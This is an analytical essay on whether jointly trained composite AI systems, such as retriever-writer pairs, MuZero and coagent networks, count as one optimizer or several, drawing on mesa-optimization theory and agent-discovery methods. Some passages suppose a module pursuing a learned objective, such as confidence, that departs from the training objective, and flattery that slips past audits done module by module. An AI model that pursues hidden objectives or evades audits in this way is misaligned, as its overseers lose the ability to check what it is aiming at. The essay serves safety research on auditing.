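# Whether a jointly trained composite AI system counts as a single optimizer

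## Modules, joint training and what "optimizer" can mean

A composite AI system is made of modules that pass outputs to one another. Each module has a defined input and output and its own parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In many question-answering systems, for example, one module, the retriever, picks documents from a collection, and another, the writer, composes an answer from the question and those documents. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a developer trains both modules on users' ratings of the finished answers. The result may be one thing that optimizes for good ratings, two things that do, or a pair of elaborate filters that don't optimize for anything. Several frameworks in AI safety give different answers, partly because they use the word "optimizer" for different things.

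### Training the pair

A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is, and a reward measures how good it is, so training lowers a loss or raises a reward. Engineers usually write a loss as a formula, which lets them compute its gradient. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A reward needs no formula and can come from a user's four-star rating. Joint training means adjusting the parameters of several modules on a single loss or reward, computed from the whole system's output.

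One way to do this is to pass gradients through both modules, and the obstacle is the picking. A retriever either hands over a document or does not. A tiny change to one of its parameters usually leaves the pick as it was, so the slope is zero and gives no direction to move in. Developers get round this by working with probabilities. The retriever assigns a probability to each document, the writer assigns a probability to the desired answer given each document, and the pair's chance of producing the answer is roughly

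P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(document | question) × P(answer | question, document)

where the sum runs over the few likeliest documents. The loss is the negative logarithm of that total. *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Deep Assertion Generation via Joint Training* (2025) applies the recipe to a system that writes assertions, the checks inside a software test.

Suppose the retriever gives each of two documents a probability of 0.5, and the writer gives the desired answer a probability of 0.8 with one document and 0.2 with the other. The total probability of the desired answer is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. Shifting the retriever's probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the total to 0.56 and cuts the loss to about 0.58. Raising the writer's 0.8 to 0.92 instead cuts the loss by the same amount. Each module's update also depends on the other module. Training raises a document's score when the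 writer does better with it than with the retriever's average pick, and the writer learns most from the documents the retriever already favours. User ratings fit this method only indirectly, because the developer can't compute gradients through a user. The developer could, for example, treat highly rated answers as the desired ones.

Reinforcement learning can use the rating directly. Each module has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. The retriever's actions are choices of documents, and the writer's are choices of words. After the modules act, a user rates the answer, and the algorithm raises the probability of the choices that preceded a better-than-usual rating. No gradient passes from the writer to the retriever, and their updates share only the rating.

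Song, Long and Chang (2026), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem*, trained a writer in this way together with a reranker, a module that re-sorts the documents a first-stage retriever has fetched. Their stated aim is to choose both sets of parameters so as to maximise one expected reward. The reward is 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise, so it measures correctness and not user satisfaction. Getting that reward to the reranker takes some work:

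- For each document, the training procedure keeps a running average of how often the answer came out right when the writer had that document.
- It draws good or bad labels at random from a smoothed version of the average.
- It then trains the reranker to score good documents above bad ones.

During training, the writer receives one document at a time so that success or failure can be attributed to that document. The writer itself learns from how the reward for its response compares with the rewards for other responses in the same batch.

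So even in a system designed around a single reward, the two modules minimize different losses. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the reranker's loss is a surrogate, not strictly equivalent to the reinforcement-learning objective behind it. They also gave the reranker some labels from a language model to help it through the early stages. This still counts as joint training because the common reward feeds both losses, although it is not the reranker's only training signal.

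A developer can also train each module on a separate loss. The retriever learns to match a person's labels of which documents are relevant to each question. The writer learns to reproduce reference answers, or to earn good ratings, from whatever documents it receives. Users' ratings of the answers then have no effect on the retriever's training, so this is not joint training, however closely the modules work together afterwards.

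Separate and joint training can produce systems that perform about equally well. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained four retriever-writer pairs with separate losses and also with a single loss whose gradient reaches both modules. Before training, the pairs gave exactly the right answer to 10.3% of the questions in HotPotQA, a standard question set. This rose to 29.3% with separate losses and 29.5% with one version of joint training. On a second set, PopQA, the corresponding figures were 12.6%, 40.6% and 41.6%, so a test of answer quality would not have shown which pairs had one loss and which had two. The jointly trained retrievers did find somewhat more of the relevant documents, though Lawton and colleagues note that larger training batches might have helped the separately trained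 ones.

Developers may freeze one module and train only the other, as *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes. A retriever trained on how well a frozen writer performs learns from the whole system's output, but this is not joint training because only one module changes. Lawton and colleagues also tried training in two phases with the same end-to-end loss, first training the writer with the retriever frozen and then the retriever with the writer frozen. This meets the definition of joint training, although the modules never change at the same time and Lawton and colleagues list it separately.

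### Three things that go by the name "optimizer"

The word "optimizer" applies most plainly to the training algorithm, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls the base optimizer. It searches over possible parameter settings and selects among them using a loss or reward, called the base objective. The result is the learned algorithm, meaning whatever the trained system computes, whether or not that computation involves search.

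The retriever and the writer share one base optimizer and one base objective when gradients run through both modules, but they have two of each when trained with separate losses. Song and colleagues' system is harder to classify because one reward feeds two update rules. It has one optimizer if we count training criteria, though we could fairly say it has two if we count training procedures.

A trained system may itself be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word for a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A learned algorithm that does this is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" serves as the opposite of "meta"). The objective it uses in this search is its learned objective, or mesa-objective, which no programmer specifies. Suppose the writer internally composes twenty drafts and releases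 the one that scores highest for sounding confident. Its learned objective is then confidence, which agrees with the base objective, the rating, only while users like confident answers.

A system's behavioural objective is the one its behaviour appears to serve, whatever happens inside it. Hubinger and colleagues make this precise using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a system's choices the reward they would maximise. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, if only a trivial one. A bottle cap, for example, acts as if its objective were to behave like a bottle cap. It keeps the water in because its designer searched for a design that would, but it runs no search itself.

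The number of searches inside the retriever and the writer depends on how the two modules work. It is zero if both merely apply learned rules of thumb, two if each runs its own search, and one if a single search has steps spread across both. Read literally, the definition seems to cover even an ordinary retriever, which scores the candidate documents and keeps the top few. Engineers wrote that search, and training supplied only the scoring rule, but the retriever may still qualify, since Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, a learning agent with a built-in tree search, as an optimizer by design. A writer that produces one word after another without comparing alternatives would not qualify. On that reading, the pair contains exactly one optimizer, the retriever, but this is probably not what people mean when they ask whether the pair is a single optimizer.

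Hubinger and colleagues also warn against picturing a mesa-optimizer as a subagent that emerges inside a network. They use the term for the network itself, insofar as it implements an optimization process. This definition is clear enough for a single network, but when one base optimizer has trained two networks together, it doesn't specify whether "the learned algorithm" is what the pair computes or what each network computes.

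A looser usage disregards how the system works inside. It counts as an optimizer any process that reliably pushes the world towards some outcome, reaching it from many starting points and despite disturbances. A thermostat and its heater qualify with respect to room temperature. Removing the best document from the collection would test whether the retriever and the writer qualify too. If the retriever finds a substitute and the ratings stay as high, the pair has some claim to be an optimizer for good ratings. The claim applies to the two together, because the retriever alone produces no answers to rate.

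The boundary of the optimizer can also be drawn more widely, to include the training algorithm and the users. While training continues on fresh ratings, they are part of the process that keeps ratings high, and that process can recover from changes that the modules could not recover from with their parameters frozen. It remains unsettled how much recovery, and from which disturbances, is enough for a system to count as an optimizer. According to *Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

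A pair of modules can therefore have one base optimizer, contain no mesa-optimizer, and at the same time belong to a larger optimizing process that includes its users. Whether the pair is one optimizer or several depends on which kind of optimizer we are counting.

### Why the count matters

Whether a composite system counts as one optimizer or several determines whose objective a safety check must examine. If each module has its own objective, an auditor can examine the retriever and the writer separately, but separate audits may miss an objective that belongs to the pair. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) is motivated by a similar concern, that several simple agents might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals unlike those of any member. The count also bears on whether limits on the parts limit the whole. Some limits on information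 do carry over. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) points out that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, so medical records that are absent from both the collection and the training data will be absent from the answers. Limits on behaviour are less dependable. A writer that passes every test for flattery could still deliver flattering answers if the retriever had come to favour flattering documents. Drexler warns that coupled services may develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He also allows that if end-to-end training scaled to very broad systems, developers might no longer be able to separate the parts and test them, though he expects broad systems to keep distinct components.

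There are four main views on how to count optimizers. On the simplest, modules trained on one shared loss or reward make up one optimizer. A stricter view, based on Hubinger and colleagues' definition, counts only searches that run inside the trained system. In Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS), general capability comes from many task-bounded services rather than one agent, which suggests counting each service separately. For Jørgensen and colleagues, the count depends on the level of description. In an actor-critic system, for example, one part chooses actions and another predicts their reward. Neither part maximises the true reward, although the pair seems to.

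## The view that one shared loss makes one optimizer

On this view, a system has as many optimizers as it has losses. A retriever and a writer trained on one loss are therefore one optimizer, and the boundary between them matters only to the engineers who maintain them. The argument for this view relies on a fact about gradient descent that is easy to check by hand.

### Two modules descending one loss

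Suppose a retriever and a writer each have a single parameter, a and b respectively, and share the loss L(a, b). At every training step, each module moves its own parameter down the slope of L with respect to that parameter. These two slopes together make up the gradient of L over (a, b). If the modules update at the same time and with the same step size, they therefore take the same step as one learner updating both parameters. Someone who saw only the parameter values after each step couldn't tell whether one program or two had made the updates.

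Take L = (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever a and b multiply to 1. Its slopes are

∂L/∂a = 2b(ab − 1)

∂L/∂b = 2a(ab − 1)

At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the loss is 0.25 and the slopes are −0.5 for a and −1 for b. With a step size of 0.1, a moves to 1.05 and b to 0.6, and the loss falls to about 0.14.

A standard way to test whether a set of updates descends a single function is to differentiate a's slope with respect to b, and b's slope with respect to a. If both slopes come from one smooth function, the two results must be equal, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Conversely, if they are equal everywhere, such a function exists. Here both cross-derivatives are 4ab − 2. The test adds nothing in this case because we already knew that the loss was shared, but it is useful when the modules have different losses.

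Suppose the retriever's loss is ab and the writer's is −ab, so that any change that lowers one raises the other. The slopes are now b and −a, and the cross-derivatives are 1 and −1. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where both slopes are zero. From (1, 1), a step of 0.1 takes the pair to (0.9, 1.1). This step and every later one increase the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1%, so the path spirals outward. As the steps get smaller, the path approaches a circle. No single function can decrease all the way around a circle, because it would have to return to its starting point with a lower value than it had there at the start.

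Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, give the general version. They treat the modules as players in a game, each with its own loss, and collect all the cross-derivatives in a matrix. If the matrix is symmetric everywhere, the game is a potential game, a class that the economists Monderer and Shapley introduced in 1996. All the players then descend one function, the potential, even if no one specified it. The losses ab and −ab are the opposite extreme: the matrix is purely antisymmetric and the updates circle. In general, games combine both kinds of behaviour.

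Developers often give modules different step sizes, and a system trained this way would fail the test as stated even when its modules share a loss. The failure is a technicality, because small enough steps still lower the loss, though not by the steepest route. Monderer and Shapley's wider definition covers this case by letting each player's loss have its own positive scaling factor.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the best-known real case of opposed losses. The generator module produces images, and the discriminator module classifies images as real or generated. Training pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator gets wrong, and the discriminator towards getting them right. Engineers can write both aims as one formula, but the discriminator's updates raise its value and the generator's updates lower it, so having one formula is not enough to make one optimizer.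 Balduzzi and colleagues list GANs among the models that "do not optimize a single objective". As a result, developers have no single number by which to measure progress, and training can be unstable. In a basic GAN experiment, simultaneous gradient descent failed completely, while a method that corrects for the antisymmetric part of the matrix converged quickly.

### How a stop-gradient breaks the match

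Modules can also fail the test when the developer has written a single loss and no part of the system is trained against another. The usual cause is a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when computing gradients, even though it depends on the parameters.

BYOL and SimSiam, two methods for teaching networks to represent images without labels, rely on this device. In SimSiam, an encoder turns two altered copies of a photograph into two lists of numbers, and a second module, the predictor, has to predict one list from the other. In a toy version with two parameters, the encoder multiplies its input by a and the predictor multiplies the result by b. For an input of 1, the loss is (ab − a)². If a = 0, the loss is zero even though the encoder outputs 0 for every input and has learned nothing.

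Ordinary gradient descent pushes a towards zero, though a does not necessarily get there. From a = 1 and b = 0.5, a step of 0.1 moves b to 0.6 and shrinks a to 0.95. Further steps bring b close to 1, while a keeps shrinking but levels off above 0.8. If the developer puts a stop-gradient on the second a, which serves as the target, the first step still moves b to 0.6 but raises a to 1.05. The encoder therefore moves in the opposite direction, even though the formula and the starting point are the same. The two cross-derivatives are both 4ab − 4a without the stop-gradient, but 4ab − 2a and 4ab − 4a with it. Because they now differ, the two modules no longer descend any common function.

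*Understanding self-supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021) proves, in a simplified model of SimSiam, that training succeeds only with the stop-gradient. BYOL goes further by taking its target from a separate copy of the network, whose parameters follow a moving average of the main network's parameters instead of the gradient. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced BYOL, hypothesizes that there is no loss that the two sets of parameters jointly descend, and compares the situation to GANs.

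Counting the losses in a system's documentation may therefore give the wrong answer even if this view is right. The reranker that Song and colleagues trained is a doubtful case. Its surrogate loss treats the writer's past success rate as given, so its updates and the writer's may not add up to the gradient of one function.

### What else passes the test

A worse problem with the test is that too many systems pass it. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, one player controls x and has loss x² + y², while the other controls y and has loss −(x² + y²). The losses are exact opposites, yet the game has a potential, x² − y², because the part of the loss that each player can affect does not depend on the other's choice.

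The same reasoning applies to unrelated systems, such as a chess program and a spam filter trained separately. Neither program's parameters appear in the other's loss, so every cross-derivative between them is zero and the pair trivially passes the test. Together, the two programs descend the sum of their losses. If descending a single function made systems one optimizer, then all unconnected training runs would together be one optimizer.

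A defender can reply that the view requires the modules to interact in the shared loss, and that it isn't enough for some function to happen to decrease. That seems right, and it excludes the chess program and the spam filter. But then the gradient equivalence isn't sufficient by itself to make the modules one optimizer. They must also interact enough, and we can't determine how much is enough from the mathematics of the updates.

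### Modules that share only a reward

The argument so far assumes that gradients can pass through the whole system. When the retriever's choice of document blocks them, the equivalence still holds if every module learns from the same reward.

The reason is a property of logarithms. The probability that the retriever picks document d and the writer then produces answer y is a product of two probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

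ln P(d, y | question) = ln P(d | question) + ln P(y | question, d)

The retriever's parameters appear only in the first term, and the writer's only in the second. Policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, multiply the reward by the slope of this logarithm. Each module can therefore compute its share of the update from its input, its choice and the reward, without access to the other module's workings.

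In the earlier two-document example, the writer succeeds 80% of the time with the better document and 20% with the worse one. If the retriever picks the better document with probability p, the pair's success rate is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which has a slope of 0.6 with respect to p. The retriever's picks and their outcomes are enough to calculate the same slope. The slope of ln p is 1/p, so picks of the better document contribute p × 0.8 × 1/p = 0.8 on average. Picks of the worse document contribute −0.2 by the same calculation, for a total of 0.6.

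In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved an early result of this kind for agents that act in parallel and receive identical payoffs. If each agent runs gradient ascent on its own policy, the parameters change at each step just as they would under a central learner that controlled all the separate policies. In *Policy Gradient Coagent Networks*, Thomas (2011) built learning algorithms for coagents (short for "conjugate agents"), his term for modules that feed into one another. He relied on a theorem from an earlier paper with Andrew Barto, but its proof was incomplete because it covered only two coagents and did not show that the decision problem it defined was the one a coagent faces.

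Kostas, Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Asynchronous Coagent Networks*, supplied the full proof. Write J for the expected total reward of the whole network, and θᵢ for the parameters of module i. After each episode, module i applies the update

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∂ ln πᵢ / ∂θᵢ

where α is the step size, γ discounts later rewards, Gₜ is the discounted reward from time t onwards, and πᵢ is the probability that the module gave to the output it produced. In effect, each module treats the other modules as part of its environment. The theorem states that the expected updates of all the modules, placed side by side, are the gradient of J. It requires that the modules share no parameters, that the parameters stay fixed while the network acts, and that each module's estimate of its own gradient is unbiased. With suitably shrinking steps and some further technical conditions, the gradient of J then goes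 to zero. Kostas and colleagues extended the result to networks with loops and to modules that run at different speeds.

### Whether the equivalence favours "one"

The theorem is an equivalence, so it equally supports describing the system as one learner improving the whole or as many separate learners, each using only its own inputs. The coagent literature uses both descriptions at once. For example, *Coagent Networks* (2023) describes each coagent as a reinforcement-learning algorithm and the network as a single policy.

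The option-critic, a well-known reinforcement learning design, can be described as one agent or as several without any change to the system. It is usually described as one agent with a hierarchical policy. Kostas and colleagues showed that it is also a network of three coagents: one decides when to abandon the current sub-policy, one selects the next, and one selects the action. The coagent description yields the design's update rules with much less algebra. The number of coagents is up to the designer, who may make every unit in a neural network a coagent, or make each coagent a deep network.

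A defender of "one" could point out that the updates can be divided all the way down to single parameters. Gradient descent on a network with a billion parameters moves each parameter down its own slope, and no one counts that as a billion optimizers. So the fact that the updates divide between modules, such as the retriever and the writer, is no evidence for counting the modules separately. I think this is correct, but it only blocks the argument for "many". It doesn't support "one", because the updates of the chess program and the spam filter can just as easily be combined into a single update.

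Failures of coordination don't settle whether the modules are separate learners either. Suppose training stalls at a point where neither module can improve the reward by changing alone, although both could by changing together. Peshkin and colleagues note that at such a point (a Nash equilibrium, in game theory) the gradient for the whole system is also zero, at least away from the edges of the parameter space. A single learner following the gradient would therefore stall there too.

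In some algorithms, the boundaries between modules do affect training. When a module works only from local information, the random choices of the other modules act as noise in its environment. Thomas showed that its updates are correct on average but vary more than those of a learner that differentiates the whole policy. He also showed that the equivalence fails for natural gradients, which rescale each step to correct for how the parameters happen to describe the policy. The rescaling uses a matrix that relates every pair of parameters. If each module rescales separately, the entries linking different modules are left out, so the direction of the combined step depends on where the designer drew the boundaries. With suitable step sizes, the system still converges to a local optimum.

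It would be odd for a pair of modules to count as one optimizer under ordinary gradients and two under natural gradients, so it is better to conclude that the learning rule can't settle how many optimizers there are. The rule does establish that a jointly trained system may have a single base objective, but we need another criterion to decide whether the system is one optimizer or several.

### Grouping decisions by the utility they serve

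*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This definition does not refer to update rules. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter makes the left square the likely place for cheese, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts going left. The mouse counts as an agent because it changes its policy, not because it went right at first.

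Kenton and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure. An experimenter alters how each variable in a system depends on its causes, lets the system adapt, and records which decision rules change. A mouse seeking cheese adapts to how slippery the ice is, but it would stop doing so if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so it values its position only as a means. The procedure counts a variable as a utility if decision rules still respond to changes in it after the experimenter cuts off its effects on everything else. A second check cuts off a decision's consequences too, to confirm that the decision rule was responding for their sake. The procedure then links each decision to the utilities it serves and assigns everything in a connected group to one agent.

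The algorithm seems to confirm the view when applied to the retriever and the writer. Suppose users begin to reward short answers. After retraining, the retriever favours concise documents and the writer writes shorter sentences. Both decision rules have responded to the same utility, the rating, so the algorithm assigns them to one agent. With separate losses, the retriever responds to the relevance labels and the writer to the scores for its text, so the algorithm finds two agents. It also finds two agents in the chess program and the spam filter, where the gradient test found one function. Grouping by utility is plainly what we want in some cases, such as an example in *Discovering Agents* in which a learner makes two decisions in succession, either of which a human may override. Both decisions serve the same utility, and the algorithm attributes them to a single agent.

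The result depends on which variables the experimenter chose to record. Someone who recorded only the sum of the chess program's and the spam filter's scores would get one agent again. In a forum discussion of the paper, Kenton said he expected a coarser choice of variables to preserve the presence of agency, but not the exact number of agents.

### The human and the robot

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that grouping decisions by utility gives the wrong result for an assistance game. In such a game, a human and a robot take turns acting to maximize the same utility, but only the human knows her preferences, and the robot has to infer them from her actions. The algorithm puts all their decisions into one group and returns a single agent. Kenton and colleagues hope that a later version will distinguish agents that share a utility, perhaps by using a condition on what each decision-maker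 remembers, called sufficient recall.

The proof that the algorithm works assumes that each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent, which rules out two agents sharing a utility. The failure follows from this assumption, so it is more damaging to the view than it may appear. When the algorithm classifies the retriever and the writer as one agent, it is applying the rule we wanted to test, so its output isn't independent evidence for that rule.

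The best reply is that the view is about shared training, not shared utility. One base optimizer adjusts the parameters of both the retriever and the writer. The human and the robot share a goal, but no common process gave it to them. The human had this goal before the robot existed and would keep it if someone switched the robot off. On this reply, the view never implied that the human and the robot were one agent.

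I find the reply convincing for the human and the robot, but a defender who uses it loses the support that the algorithm seemed to offer, because the algorithm takes no account of where a utility came from. The reply also doesn't settle harder cases. A developer might train two delivery robots on one reward for total parcels delivered, then send them to opposite ends of a city with no means of communication. The robots share an origin and an objective, but many people would still call them two agents. The defender must either accept that they are one agent or add a further condition about what the parts can know of each other.

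### The training process and the finished product

The other objection is that the optimizer may be the training process rather than the trained system. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. Most trained systems can't change much once training ends, so they accept that a reinforcement-learning training process is an agent but the policy it produces is in general not one. They compare the policy to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent.

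The retriever and the writer fit the same pattern. Their shift to short answers required retraining. With frozen parameters, they would keep producing long answers as the ratings fell. So when the algorithm finds one agent, that agent includes the training process, and the system the developer ships is only part of it. In the vocabulary of Hubinger and colleagues, we have counted base optimizers but have not yet found out anything about the learned algorithm. The forum essay *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* raises a similar concern about wording. It favors calling the trained product a "policy", because "agent" assumes what needs to be shown.

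Kenton and colleagues' defence is that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. We can't explain why a thermostat switches on in the cold without mentioning that someone designed it to keep rooms warm. Similarly, the best explanation of why a frozen retriever favours concise documents may be that they once led to good ratings. The training reward, which both modules share, is a reasonable guide to what the pair will do in conditions like those of training.

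The defence is weaker for a safety check, because the auditor is often most concerned with conditions unlike those of training. Under those conditions it matters whether the product itself responds to changed consequences, and the words "in general" allow for frozen systems that do. Suppose the writer is a large language model that can read the whole conversation, while the retriever receives only the latest question. When a user complains that long answers are no use to her, the writer's next answers are shorter, although its parameters have not changed. The retriever keeps fetching the same long documents. By the causal definition, the writer has some claim to be an agent in its own right during that conversation, but the retriever does not. The count is one both for the training process, which used a single reward, and for the frozen product, but in the frozen product the agent is the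 writer alone.

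## The view that only internal search makes an optimizer

On a stricter view, taken from Hubinger and colleagues, a trained system is an optimizer only if it runs an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. How the system was trained does not matter.

This view rules out the bottle cap, however reliably it keeps the water in, because only its designer compared options. It generally rules out image classifiers too. Training searches for parameters that give few errors, but the resulting classifier labels each picture without comparing alternatives.

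On this view, sharing a loss does not determine whether the retriever and the writer form a single optimizer. The loss helped select their parameters, but it has no further effect on their outputs once training ends. It also depends only on the answers, and many internal arrangements can give the same answers. Two training runs might reach the same loss even if one produces a pair that runs no search and the other produces a pair with a search in each module.

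### Why the definition looks inside

In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan suggested to Evan Hubinger that it would be easier to define optimizers by their behaviour, especially as gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour. Hubinger agreed about gradient descent, but replied that behaviour in training can't distinguish a network that searches from one that has learned rules of thumb. The two may give identical outputs on every training example but different outputs on new ones.

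A writer that releases the most confident of its twenty drafts might get similar ratings from users to one that has only picked up confident phrases. If users then start asking about an unfamiliar subject, the first writer can still find its most confident draft, but the second may have no suitable phrases. An auditor who wants to predict how the composite system will behave outside training therefore has reason to ask whether it contains a search.

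Hubinger also argued that training may favour search because it is a relatively simple procedure that generalizes well. The definition specifies what training would have to build, so researchers can ask how likely training is to build it, but the answer is hard to check. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues conceded that it would be difficult to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, partly because researchers could see little of how networks worked and partly because "optimizer" had no general and precise definition.

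### Being an optimizer and containing one

Hubinger and colleagues apply "mesa-optimizer" to a whole network, not to a subagent inside it. Hubinger later remarked that the alternative term "inner optimizer" had consistently led readers to imagine several optimizing subsystems. He thought it very unlikely that part of a network would become an agent, since he saw no clear advantage that would lead gradient descent to select such a network. One reader disagreed, arguing that training might resemble evolution, which can settle into many arrangements, some with subagents.

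Another objection came from a reader in the online discussion of the original paper. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that models people will probably have to reason about optimization, because people often optimize, and that it could reuse the same machinery to choose its own actions. The reader objected that such a network has a policy that decides how to use the machinery, sometimes to predict other people's plans and sometimes to make its own. The policy then contains an optimizer, which is different from being one. The response was that the network would learn all of this in training, which the reader had not disputed.

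The dispute matters more for a composite system than for a single network, because "the learned algorithm" could be the pair or each module. The count depends on the choice:

| How the retriever and the writer work | Searches the pair contains | Mesa-optimizers if the pair is one learned algorithm | Mesa-optimizers if each module is a learned algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both apply learned rules of thumb | 0 | 0 | 0 |
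| Only the writer searches | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each runs its own search | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One search has steps in both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Treating the pair as one learned algorithm hides whether it contains one search or two. But if each module is treated as a learned algorithm, a search that neither carries out alone is missed, and an auditor who examined the modules separately could miss it too. Counting the searches in the system avoids both problems, so it seems the better reading for composites, though it departs from the wording of the original definition.

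Hubinger's doubt about subagents also applies less here. The writer is only part of the pair, but it is a full network with its own inputs, outputs and parameters. If search helps a network that works alone, it could help the writer for the same reasons.

### MuZero's programmed search

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a composite system in which the search is easy to find. MuZero plays board games and video games without any prior knowledge of their rules. It has three learned parts:

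- The representation network turns the board or screen into an internal state, which is a set of numbers.
- The dynamics network takes an internal state and a possible move, and predicts the next state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction network takes an internal state and gives a probability for each move, along with a value, its estimate of the reward still to come.

Engineers wrote a tree search that uses these networks. In each simulation, the search follows a sequence of possible moves, using the dynamics network to predict where they lead and the prediction network to evaluate the result. The search runs 800 simulations per turn in board games and 50 in Atari video games. MuZero then samples a move, with probabilities that depend on how often the search tried each one.

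Training adjusts all three networks together. It takes a stretch of past play, runs the networks forward along the moves that MuZero actually made, and minimizes

loss = Σₖ (reward errorₖ + value errorₖ + policy errorₖ) + c‖θ‖²

where k counts the steps ahead, from 0 to 5, and the last term discourages large parameters. The policy error measures how far the prediction network's move probabilities are from those the search arrived at. The search therefore helps to train the networks that guide it, and the targets in the loss shift as the networks improve.

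None of the three networks has to be an optimizer for the whole system to be one. The representation network only encodes the position, the dynamics network only simulates, and the prediction network can suggest moves without comparing where they lead. The tree search does compare them, but it has no learned parameters, so it isn't a module in the sense that the retriever and the writer are. It also depends on the networks for what it searches through and the scores it compares. Only the whole assembly meets the criterion, so it counts as one optimizer.

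MuZero is still not a clear case of a mesa-optimizer, because training did not produce the search. In the discussion of the original paper, one reply excluded systems with hard-coded search for this reason. TreeQN also has a built-in search, but in its network layers, which are arranged as a tree that searches over a learned, simplified model of the environment. In both systems, engineers designed the search procedure, but the scores come from learned parameters, so the objective can be wrong even when the search is what the engineers intended.

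If training had also produced the search, the system could still count as one optimizer, but it would be harder to audit. In MuZero, the auditor knows which outputs the search uses as scores and can switch the search off. In a network that had learned to search, the auditor would first have to find the parameters that represented the objective. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building in a search reduces the benefit of learning another, though it doesn't rule one out. If MuZero's prediction network learned to plan internally, MuZero would have two searches, one nested inside the other.

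Schrittwieser and colleagues came close to testing the system without its programmed search. They ran the trained system with a single simulation, so it took moves straight from the prediction network. It still played Atari games well. More simulations improved its Atari scores only slightly, with no further gain beyond about 100, though search helped much more in Go. So deleting the search would remove the one clear optimizer from the system but leave much of its Atari play intact.

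Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the prediction network had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". This could mean that it had memorized the kinds of moves that search recommends, or that it had learned to run a search of its own. The network would count as an optimizer under the criterion only in the second case, but the scores are consistent with both.

### Planning that nobody programmed

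Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training should favour a learned search. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. If the network performs x bits of search in each situation, and training spends f(x) bits on building the ability to do so, then each situation receives

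(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Training has to divide its effort among all the situations, whereas the network can apply its whole search to the one it faces. Take P = 100 and, purely for illustration, f(x) = x². With two kinds of situation, the best x is 1, and search raises the total only from 50 to 50.5. With ten, the best x is 5, and the total rises from 10 to 12.5. The model makes questionable simplifying assumptions, as its authors acknowledge, and it treats the learned algorithm as a single unit. It might suggest how much searching a composite system will do, but not which module will do it.

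Sokoban is the kind of task for which this model predicts search. Each level is a new puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no programmed search and no separate model of the game. The network has three layers, and each layer runs three times before every move. It also carries information from one move to the next, a feature that Hubinger and colleagues had expected to make learned search easier.

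Bush and colleagues say that a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They used a different kind of evidence for each part:

- To look for plans, they trained probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activity at one square and predict what will happen there. One kind predicted the direction from which the player would next enter the square, and another the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board.
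- To look for evaluation, they watched the decoded plans develop. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes dropped an obvious route that turned out to be blocked. When they made the player stand still for five steps, the plans kept improving.
- To test whether plans affect moves, they edited the network's internal activity to favour the longer of two routes. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by that route.

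The edits were made in one layer at a time, on 200 levels designed around the player's route and 200 designed around a box's route. The table compares edits based on trained probes with edits of similar size based on random probes.

| Layer edited | Player's route, trained | Player's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
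| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

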